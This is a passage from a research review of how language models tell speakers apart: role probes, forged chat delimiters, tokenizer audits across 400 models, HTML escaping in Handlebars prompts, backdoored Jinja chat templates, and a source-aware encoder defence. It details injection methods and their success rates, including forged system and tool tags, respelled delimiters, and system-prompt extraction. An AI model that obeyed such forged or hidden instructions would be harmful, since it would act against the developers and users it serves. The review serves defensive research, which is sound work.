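Hidden tokenization complicated Zhan and colleagues' comparison of their results with those of *ChatInject* (Chang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the forged-template attack they built on. Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B through a hosted service, where forged delimiters succeeded in 65.9% of direct-harm cases, compared with 84.8% when Zhan and colleagues hosted the model themselves. The service might have split the delimiters. But plain injections, which contain no delimiters, also succeeded less often on the service (10.7% compared with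 20.4%), so something else must have differed as well.

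## Experiments on whether models tell speakers apart by tags or by style

Even when the tokenizer gives every delimiter its reserved id, a model can also use the style and content of a message to work out who is speaking. Users ask questions, tools return data, and a model's own reasoning has recognisable phrasing. In an ordinary conversation, these cues agree with the role tags (the delimiters and role names that open and close a message), so researchers can't tell from a sensible reply which cue the model used. To find out, they have put text inside the wrong tags or moved the same text from one role to another.

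### Reading a role from the model's internal state

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the role that a model internally assigns to each token. As a model processes a prompt, every layer computes a new vector for each token, which also reflects the tokens before it. Ye and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from one of these vectors which role's tags enclosed the token.

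A probe trained on real conversations might have learned only that questions usually come from users, so the researchers used web text with no obvious speaker. For each model, they took 250 passages and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The five copies had the same words, so the probe could tell them apart only by the effect of the tags. Random filler kept a passage's position from revealing its role.

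For a token t with vector hₜ, the probe calculates

P(role | hₜ)

for each role, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness". For reasoning the term is "CoTness", after "chain of thought". They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text it hadn't seen and could also identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

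### When the tag and the writing style disagree

The first test used a short conversation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside a single user message, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness.

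The probe had learned only what tags do to the vectors, so text that reads like reasoning must shift the vectors in the same direction as a reasoning tag, and by more than a contradictory tag shifts them back. Details of tokenization can contribute to this. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts directly after a delimiter, so an opening `The` has no space before it and gets a different token id from ` The` in mid-sentence. Only the version without a space raised CoTness strongly.

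Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. The user messages came from two public collections, and each model wrote its own replies. This time the wrong tags were tool tags, as if the conversation had arrived in a tool's output. The table gives the results for the users' messages:

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
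| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If tags determined the role, the last column would be close to 100%. The tags had some effect, since Toolness on the Qwen model was only 4.1% in user tags, but they fell far short of overriding the style. They had even less effect on the models' own replies, which kept an Assistantness of 85% to 98% in tool tags.

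Position was the strongest cue for the system role. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens from the start. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%. They ran this experiment on only one model.

These scores partly predict the model's behaviour but leave much of it unexplained. Ye and colleagues built a prompt-injection attack based on the finding, and it succeeded more often when the probe assigned the injected text more strongly to the role it imitated. They also gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system and user messages contained conflicting instructions. The ratio of Systemness to Userness, measured before the model replied, predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74,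 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.59.

### What the probe leaves open

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal vectors). This goes further than their evidence. The probe has to divide 100% probability among a fixed set of roles, so a passage in a strong style will score highly for one of them even if the model also has information about the true tag. The probe also ignores the tags' vectors, where a model could store the speaker's identity and use attention to look it up when it replies.

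The result of the experiment with a single user message has another possible explanation. To understand a transcript that a user has pasted, a model has to track who said what in it, as well as the fact that the user sent all of it. High CoTness may therefore mean only that the model recognises the text as reasoning, not that it mistakes the text for reasoning it has just done. The link with behaviour suggests that the model does sometimes make this mistake, but the probe can't distinguish the two cases.

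The results may also depend on the model. In their online write-up, Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but that fewer did so for reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b is an especially clear case. They also say that leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They attribute this to the models having learned to discount text that looks like reasoning, not to better recognition of tags, but outsiders can't check this because they can't run the probe on closed models.

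### Shortcuts based on task and position

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already found that models use position as a cue in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, a study of what models learn when developers train them to keep roles apart. In their setting, the system message contains the task and the user message is only material to work on. For example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples like this and tested it on hostile messages that players had written for online games, so the model couldn't pass by memorising attacks.

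Although the training seemed to work, the model had learned to recognise the instruction by the kind of task it described, wherever it appeared. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies hardly changed. They then added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that still followed the system message, and the model's resistance to one set of hijacking attempts rose from 33% to 72%.

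The model also turned out to use a second shortcut, which was to rely on how close text was to the start of the sequence. In a simplified test, it was right every time when the system message began with the key instruction, but its accuracy fell below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. Placing the same sentences after the instruction lowered accuracy much less. To check that distance from the start was responsible, the researchers left the text alone and changed only the position ids, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. As they moved the instruction's ids further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. The delimiters were correct throughout, so the model had evidently not learned to rely on them.

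Wang and colleagues then used position ids to mark the boundary between roles. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has k + 1. They trained the model with k + 1 + d instead. With d = 512, a system message that ends at position 8 is followed by a user message that starts at 521. The order of tokens within each message stays the same.

With the original training data, the gap raised Llama-3-8B's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 62%, and that of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 70% to 92%. Resistance to hijacking rose less, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma, and Llama did slightly worse on one other test. The gap also reduced the harm from extra sentences at the start of the prompt. Training the vectors of the header delimiters instead hardly helped, and Llama scored 35% on extraction and 32% on hijacking. This is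 probably because a delimiter occurs at one point, whereas the gap changes the position of every user token.

A test on GPT-3.5 shows that training against attacks can make a model less sensitive to roles. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added an order to ignore that rule. The original model refused every time when the order was in the user message, but only 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After training to resist injected instructions, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. It had apparently learned to disregard orders worded this way, whichever message they were in.

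### The same claim in different roles

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found that role had much larger effects. They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also added a copy of the statement in a user message, a tool result, or a system message with `<memory>` tags around it. A second model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

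They tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each. They chose only problems where the model had failed to correct the error unprompted. In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one of the new roles made the model flag errors significantly more often. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this held in nine. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

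Adding a copy also repeats the error and places it close to the request to check for errors, so some of the increase might have nothing to do with roles. Chen and colleagues ran several controls on arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-72B:

| Where the second copy appeared | Replies that flagged the error |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| In the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In square brackets, with no role | 33.3% |
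| In neutral XML tags, with no role | 40.0% |
| In a system message, in nonsense tags (`<xqzy>`) | 30.0% |
| In a user message | 43.3% |
| In a tool result | 43.3% |
| In a system message, in `<memory>` tags | 70.0% |

Repetition explains little of the increase, since a copy in the model's own reasoning added less than 7 points. But the role explains less than the researchers' account suggests. A system message with nonsense tags did no better than a pair of brackets, but with `<memory>` tags it did 40 points better. Both versions had the same role and delimiters, so the difference came from the word used in the tags, which is ordinary text.

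The results for Llama-3.3-70B are better evidence that the role itself matters. The model never flagged the error without a second copy. It flagged the error 60.0% of the time when the copy was in a user message and 3.3% of the time when it was in a tool result. The statement was the same in both cases and had no descriptive tag around it, although the tool result came with the name of a calculator.

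Changing the role affected what the models mentioned more than whether they answered correctly. On the arithmetic problems, the two large models gave the correct final answer 70% to 77% of the time even without a second copy, usually by recalculating without comment. No role changed this rate significantly, so an experiment that scored only final answers would have found no reliable effect.

In the study, Gemma-3-12B scored 30.0% when the second copy was in a tool result, the same as with no second copy. Its chat template has no tool role and removes tool messages, so the model never received the copy.

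### Separators with no reserved id

Markers that have nothing to do with roles can change a model's behaviour. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 options such as a line break, a comma and a hash sign. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and put the examples and the question in one user message.

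| Model | Best score | Worst score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 33.7% | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 41.5% | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% | 30.8% | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 33.0% | 45.6 |

The study's summary gives the variation as "±23%", but that matches only the Qwen model's results. The reported differences are between the best and worst of 30 characters, and most separators scored much closer together. GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, so its 33.0% with a question mark was unusually low. On another benchmark, ARC-challenge, the Qwen model's scores varied by less than two points.

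The separator seems to affect which parts of the prompt the model uses. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key among examples, the correct key's measured influence on the output was 25% higher with line breaks between the examples than with spaces. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score by 14.2 points. This is what you would expect if the model had trouble finding where one example ends and the next begins.

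An ordinary character can therefore act as a structural marker, with effects as large as some that researchers have found for reserved delimiters. But each prompt was a single user message, so the experiment provides no evidence about how models identify speakers.

### Can the results be reconciled?

The results differ most between the probes, in which tags hardly mattered, and two experiments on behaviour. In one, Zhan and colleagues found that reserved ids raised the success rate of forged messages by nearly 60 points on some models. In the other, Llama-3.3-70B responded very differently to the same claim depending on whether it appeared in a user message or a tool result.

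Much of this could come from the choice of models. Versions of gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B appear in both the probe study and the role-relabelling study, and moving the claim to a user message or tool result had no significant effect on either. For gpt-oss-20b, this may only be because it already flagged 76.7% of errors. But Qwen3-30B started at 53.3%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and it improved only with the `<memory>` block. Qwen3-8B, from the same family, relies mostly on the text of delimiters when its reasoning is on. Some of the largest effects of tags on behaviour were on Llama models, which Ye and colleagues did not test.

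However, Wang and colleagues did use a Llama model, and it made little use of delimiters. Their result may still be compatible with that of Zhan and colleagues, because a role tag both starts a new message and identifies its speaker. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the forged delimiters' vectors with that of an unrelated reserved token, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B remained almost as effective. A model that responds to the start of a new message but is less sensitive to who sent it would be vulnerable to forged boundaries and also confuse system and user text. The role-relabelling result on Llama-3.3-70B fits this explanation less well, since a user message and a tool result are both new messages.

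The text inside the tags also differs. A bare sum and the web text used to train the probes both offer few clues about who wrote them. The probes could identify the tag accurately on web text, so tags do leave a clear trace when no strong style competes with them. This would explain why a change of role can matter for a bare claim but have little effect for a page of typical reasoning. It doesn't explain the forged messages, because an order to book an appointment already sounds like a user, yet reserved ids still made it much more effective on most of the models.

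Chen and colleagues also tried to predict whether Qwen2.5-72B would flag an error, using a probe on a single vector that summarised the end of the prompt. The probe did no better than always guessing the more common outcome, even though relabelling had raised the flagging rate by 53 points. The method was crude, but the result shows that a simple probe can miss a difference that affects the model's behaviour.

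Model size is a less promising explanation for the conflict, since the two gpt-oss models gave similar results even though one is six times the size of the other. Faulty parsing can't explain it, because the probe study used each model's own chat format. Whether a model reasons before it replies can't explain the probe scores, which come from the prompt alone.

The evidence contradicts the broadest claims on both sides. Tags have some effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, because changing only the vectors at the forged delimiters' positions could cut an attack's success by 40 points. The role label can't be the main reason Qwen2.5-72B flags an error, because the same role with a meaningless word in the tags had so little effect.

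One direct test would run the role probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the same forged messages, once with the tags as reserved ids and once as subwords. If the reserved ids make the injected order score much higher as system text, tags strongly influence that model's internal vectors and the probe study's conclusion doesn't extend to it. If the scores stay the same while the model's actions change, the probes miss information the model uses.

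## Audits of tokenizers and prompt software, and the repairs they suggest

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the token ids. In a working service, the serving software and the model's tokenizer configuration determine them, often with default settings. Audits of one popular server, the tokenizers of 400 models and a common template language show that delimiter text often gets through where a developer might expect it to be blocked.

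### What vLLM does with a typed delimiter

Zhan and colleagues tested vLLM 0.11.0 by putting six chat and tool delimiters in an ordinary user message and in a tool's output. All six reached the model as reserved ids in both places.

vLLM has used Hugging Face's function `apply_chat_template` to build its prompts, so the result bears on Willison's question about whether that function handles typed delimiters safely. It evidently gives no protection by itself.

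vLLM had reached version 0.26.0 by July 2026, so the check describes an old release. A security notice covers some of the versions in between. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a crash in versions 0.6.1 to 0.19.1. Models that accept images use placeholder tokens to mark where an image belongs in the prompt. If a user typed the placeholders' text without attaching an image, vLLM parsed it as control tokens, looked for image data that didn't exist, and stopped with an error. A single request could cause this, which makes it the same kind of crash that Ding demonstrated at Black Hat.

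According to Debian's *CVE-2026-44222*, vLLM 0.20.0 fixed the flaw. The immediate cause of the crash was that vLLM didn't check whether the image data existed. Adding that check would prevent the crash even if vLLM still parsed typed placeholders as control tokens, and it's unclear from either notice whether vLLM now treats them as text.

Some of vLLM's newer code is closer to the design that OpenAI preferred in 2023. For the Inkling model family, vLLM converts messages directly to token ids and never builds the whole prompt as a string. One function supplies the delimiters and another encodes the message text. However, the text function calls the Hugging Face tokenizer with `add_special_tokens` turned off and doesn't turn on splitting. Unless other code prevents it, a delimiter typed into an Inkling message could still get its reserved id. A short test would settle this, but nobody seems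 to have published one for any version after 0.11.0.

### Tokens that the splitting option misses

An operator who finds that typed delimiters are encoded as reserved ids can turn on Hugging Face's splitting option for untrusted text, but it splits only the added tokens that the tokenizer's configuration labels `special: true`. Added tokens labelled `special: false` also have reserved ids, and the option leaves them intact.

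Qwen3-8B's configuration marks `<|im_start|>` as `special: true` and `<tool_response>` as `special: false`. With the option on, the tokenizer splits a typed `<|im_start|>` into six subwords but still converts a typed `<tool_response>` into one reserved id. That tag encloses tool output, where an agent is most likely to encounter text written by a stranger.

The tool tags are probably labelled as non-special because software that runs tools has to find the model's tool calls in its decoded reply. If the tags were labelled as special, `skip_special_tokens` would remove them from that reply. However, the non-special label leaves a gap in the protection of input.

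To find out how common the gap is, Zhan and colleagues tested the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loads without custom code. They encoded the text of each added token separately, with the splitting option off and then on. If both attempts produced the same single id, the option had missed that token. They sorted the missed tokens by function, because model families spell equivalent tags differently. Grouping the tokenizers that behaved identically left 67 distinct configurations.

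They also checked that someone could produce each id by typing. They counted a token only if its id appeared in the finished prompt when a message contained the token's text, and didn't appear otherwise. The second condition excludes tokens that the template adds anyway. An attacker could still add an extra copy of one of those, so the researchers regard their count as a lower bound.

The option missed 1 to 19 tool-protocol tokens (median 4) in 33 of the 67 configurations. These 33 cover 255 of the 400 models, an average of about eight each, compared with about four for each of the others, so the gap is more common among widely reused tokenizers. The option also missed a role marker in four models.

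| Models | Added tokens the option misses | Of these, tool-protocol or reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3 (8B and six others) | 12 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

The survey's category of tool-protocol tokens also includes the delimiters around a model's reasoning, which account for two of the six on Qwen3-8B. A configuration with only one or two missed tokens could therefore have no exposed tool tags, so the figure of 33 may be somewhat too high for tool output specifically. The figure also doesn't measure how many services use the option. A service that leaves it off, as Hugging Face does by default, has a larger problem, because typed role markers get through as well.

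In the controlled experiments, the forged second tool result used only tokens that the option misses, so its identity gaps show how much those tokens help an attacker. On Qwen3-8B, the reserved ids raised the forged result's success rate by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 points for a forged system message in the same experiment. Two further samples of cases gave similar gaps of 9.7 and 10.3 points.

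On GLM-4.5, the forged tool result's success rate was about 51 percentage points lower than the forged system message's, which would put it at only about 20%. The reserved ids added 15.7 points, so they account for most of that 20%. For these models, the splitting option blocks the reserved ids used in the forged system message, the stronger attack, but not those used in the weaker forged tool result.

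### HTML escaping in prompt templates

A developer's template can also change delimiter text before it reaches the server. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) studied Handlebars, a template language for web pages that is also the default prompt format in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI applications.

A Handlebars template has slots that the program later fills with text. Double braces, as in `{{document}}`, apply HTML escaping, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in a web page with codes, so `<` becomes `&lt;` and `>` becomes `&gt;`. Triple braces, as in `{{{document}}}`, insert the text unchanged. The Handlebars documentation presents double braces as the safe choice because they prevent a visitor's text from running as part of the page.

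In a prompt, double braces turn `<|im_start|>` into `&lt;|im_start|&gt;`, which no longer matches the delimiter. But square brackets, colons and hash signs have no special meaning in HTML, so escaping leaves them alone. Rashidi counted how many markers of each style survived, and then tested whether four models obeyed an instruction hidden in the inserted text. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, when the instruction was to abandon the task and print a code word:

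| Style of marker | Markers that survive escaping | Attack success, triple braces | Attack success, double braces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags such as `<system>` | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |
| Llama 2 (`[INST]` and `<<SYS>>`) | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| `Human:` and `Assistant:` | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings such as `### System` | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
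| No markers | – | 88% | 90% |

Escaping helped only where it changed the markers, but the proportion of markers that survived did not predict how much it helped. None of the ChatML markers survived, yet the attack's success rate hardly changed. The Llama 2 attack failed completely even though a third of its markers were intact.

The rates also can't be compared between styles, because the developer's part of the prompt used the same style as the attack. That may be why a forged ChatML turn did much worse than a plain instruction. Rashidi attributes this to GPT-4o mini not accepting ChatML markers inside a message as authoritative.

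An effect would have been harder to detect on the other models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini obeyed the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time with either kind of brace, and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. In a second attack, a request for a secret that the model had been instructed to protect, escaping made no statistically significant difference on any model. The study's 5,760 trials repeated only 16 scenarios with different markers and models. The count of surviving markers is firmer evidence than the success rates, because it depends only on which characters Handlebars rewrites.

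Rashidi sent each prompt to a hosted service as one user message and assumed that the model received the markers as ordinary text. On a server that parses typed delimiters, an unescaped marker would get its reserved id, so Rashidi expects the choice of braces to matter more. Even there, escaping would protect against a marker only by chance. It covers `<tool_response>`, which Hugging Face's splitting option misses on Qwen3-8B, but not `[INST]`, which has a reserved id in Mistral AI's later tokenizers.

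Web escaping also suits prompts poorly because a browser turns `&lt;` back into an angle bracket before showing the page, but nothing does this for a language model. If a user submits the line `if (a < b)`, the model receives `if (a &lt; b)`. Rashidi calls escaping harmless and recommends leaving it on, but this is doubtful for an application that handles code, because a model will often understand the altered line but may then reproduce it with the escape codes still in it.

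### A downloaded chat template is a program

Splitting and escaping protect the prompt from text that a user or tool supplies. Both rely on the rest of the prompt being what the developer intended. An open model's chat template usually comes in the same download as the model's parameters. The template is a program in the Jinja2 language that runs every time the software builds a prompt.

*The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) describes how a malicious template could add hidden instructions, drop every system message, or change "do not" to "please" in the user's text. The template could be written to do this only after a certain phrase or date. A filter that checks the user's message wouldn't catch the changes, because the template runs after the filter. In 2024, one program for running models executed templates without restrictions, so a template could run commands on the user's computer.

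Elliott cites a test by Fogel and colleagues on 18 models and four serving programs. Their altered templates reduced the models' accuracy from 90% to 15% when the trigger appeared, but the models behaved normally without it. Ordinary testing would probably miss such a template, and the automated scans on the largest site for open models did miss the altered templates. Elliott recommends comparing the downloaded template byte for byte with a trusted copy, since a site can display one template while the file contains another.

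Innocent mistakes can have similar effects. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces failed tool calls by the Kimi K2 model to a setting that vLLM didn't pass to the template. Without it, the template left out the opening of the assistant's message, so the prompt ended right after the user's text. When an engineer built the prompt separately and included the opening, most of the failures disappeared. Anyone who runs an open model can look for such mistakes by printing the finished prompt and its token ids.

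### Encoding text according to its source

Zhan and colleagues propose a source-aware encoder to repair the handling of typed delimiters. It converts text to tokens differently depending on who supplied it. Suppose a user asks `What does <|im_end|> do?`. The software splits the prompt into the template's text before the message, the message itself, and the template's text after it. The normal tokenizer encodes the template's text, so the real delimiters get their reserved ids.

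A modified copy of the tokenizer encodes the message. It works in the usual way except that it never searches for delimiters, so `<|im_end|>` becomes ordinary subwords. The software then joins the three lists of ids:

ids = encode(before) + encode_plain(message) + encode(after)

The software has to join the parts of a prompt after encoding them. If the tokenizer doesn't search for delimiters, it encodes Qwen's line of Python, `print("<|endoftext|>")`, as eight ids. But if another part of the software turns those ids back into text and passes it to a default tokenizer, that tokenizer produces four ids, including the reserved one, because nothing in the text shows that an earlier step had split the delimiter.

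In tests on 120 attack prompts for each of two models, encoding the joined text instead of the separate parts made the prompts shorter, because the forged delimiters became single ids again. A service that uses the encoder therefore has to send the model the ids rather than the joined text.

They also describe two implementations that look correct but aren't. One turns on Hugging Face's splitting option for the user's text, but this leaves every token marked `special: false` as a single id, without warning.

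The other method is to call the part of the tokenizer that runs the subword algorithm directly. This avoids the search for delimiters but skips the steps that prepare the text. Leading spaces and accents stored separately from their letters disappear, and an emoji produces no tokens. This method handles delimiters correctly because they consist of plain keyboard characters, so a developer who tests it only on delimiters would find nothing wrong. A better test would also include accents, emoji and leading spaces, and would check that the ids decode to exactly the original text and that none is reserved.

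For a few tokenizers, removing the search isn't enough. Five of Kimi-K2's tool-protocol tokens have ids within the ordinary vocabulary, so the subword algorithm could produce them by itself. The researchers instead divide the text into the fewest vocabulary entries possible without using any reserved id. Such a division always exists because the vocabulary includes an entry for every possible byte. On Kimi-K2, this method excluded all five ids and preserved the text exactly.

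Encoding the parts separately can also change the tokens where they meet. Zhan and colleagues found at most one extra token per prompt on Qwen3-8B and none on Llama-3.1. But some templates put a space before the message so that the tokenizer can combine it with the first word, as it would in the middle of a sentence. The llama.cpp project warns that encoding the template's text and the message separately turns this space into a separate token. The model then receives a slightly different sequence from the one used in training.

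### Keeping track of who wrote what

The encoder works only if the software tracks which text is untrusted, and that information is easy to lose. In Rashidi's tests, Handlebars combined the developer's instructions and the inserted document into one message before it was sent. A server receiving that message couldn't have distinguished the two, however carefully it encoded the text.

llama.cpp has a way to retain the information while the template runs. Its template engine can mark text that came from the user and return the prompt as a list of parts, each labelled as input or not. A program such as llama-server can then parse delimiters only in the template's own parts. The engine provides the labels, and it is up to each program to act on them.

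Marking can break templates that build a delimiter partly from input, for example by putting a message's role name between brackets, because the engine treats the role name as user text. The `join` function may also leave a gap. When the engine adds one string to another, it keeps them as separate parts with their own labels, but it labels the result of `join` as input only if every piece was input. A template that joined the user's words with its own text would apparently turn the user's words into trusted text.

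A developer can also send the labels with the request. ruediste (2025), in *[Frontend] Add segments to OpenAI Requests*, proposed letting vLLM's users divide a prompt into segments, each with its own setting for whether to split delimiters. The example was code completion, in which delimiters separate the code before a gap from the code after it. vLLM would parse those delimiters but split any that appeared in the code itself. It is unclear whether vLLM adopted the proposal. Splitting would still have missed `special: false` tokens, but the request would have marked the text the server should protect.

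### Faithfulness to what the user wrote

Deleting delimiters is simpler, since it needs only a list of strings or a pattern, but nobody can recover the user's original text from what is left. Zhan and colleagues object to this in the filter used by StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection. The ids from their own encoder always decode to the user's exact text.

| Treatment of untrusted text | Typed role marker (`special: true`) | Typed `<tool_response>` (`special: false`) | Text the model receives |
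|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting option | Subwords | Reserved id | As written |
| HTML escaping | Subwords, if the marker has angle brackets | Subwords | Brackets replaced by codes |
| Deletion | Removed, if listed | Removed, if listed | Pieces missing |
| Source-aware encoder | Subwords | Subwords | As written |

The encoder does not change most text. With the tokenizers of three model families, it changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo or 17 from InjecAgent. In 57 AgentDojo tasks without an attack, agents succeeded 69.0% of the time with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference was not statistically significant and is most likely noise, since the encoder changes only text that contains delimiters.

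The encoder changes the token ids for text that quotes delimiters, such as a question about chat templates, but the model still receives every character.

### Respelled delimiters

The encoder stops a user from producing a reserved id, but it can't stop a model from responding to other text that resembles a delimiter or has a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing the forged delimiters with alternative spellings that contain no reserved ids. They first tried six spellings that they had fixed in advance, then searched for better ones on a separate set of cases. These are the highest success rates for direct harm:

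| Model | Without the encoder | With it, six fixed spellings | With it, best spelling found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

Against the most effective spelling, the encoder lowered the attack's success rate by 1.6 to 12.2 points. A test with only the six fixed spellings would have suggested that it cut the rate by at least half on Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5. The encoder did not reduce the success rate for data theft, which the researchers tested against the most effective spelling only on Qwen3-8B.

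The encoder therefore protects against accidents and copied attacks much better than against an attacker who has studied the model. It should protect more reliably against crashes like vLLM's, because the code that failed counted reserved ids. A respelled placeholder might still influence a model, but that code wouldn't count it.
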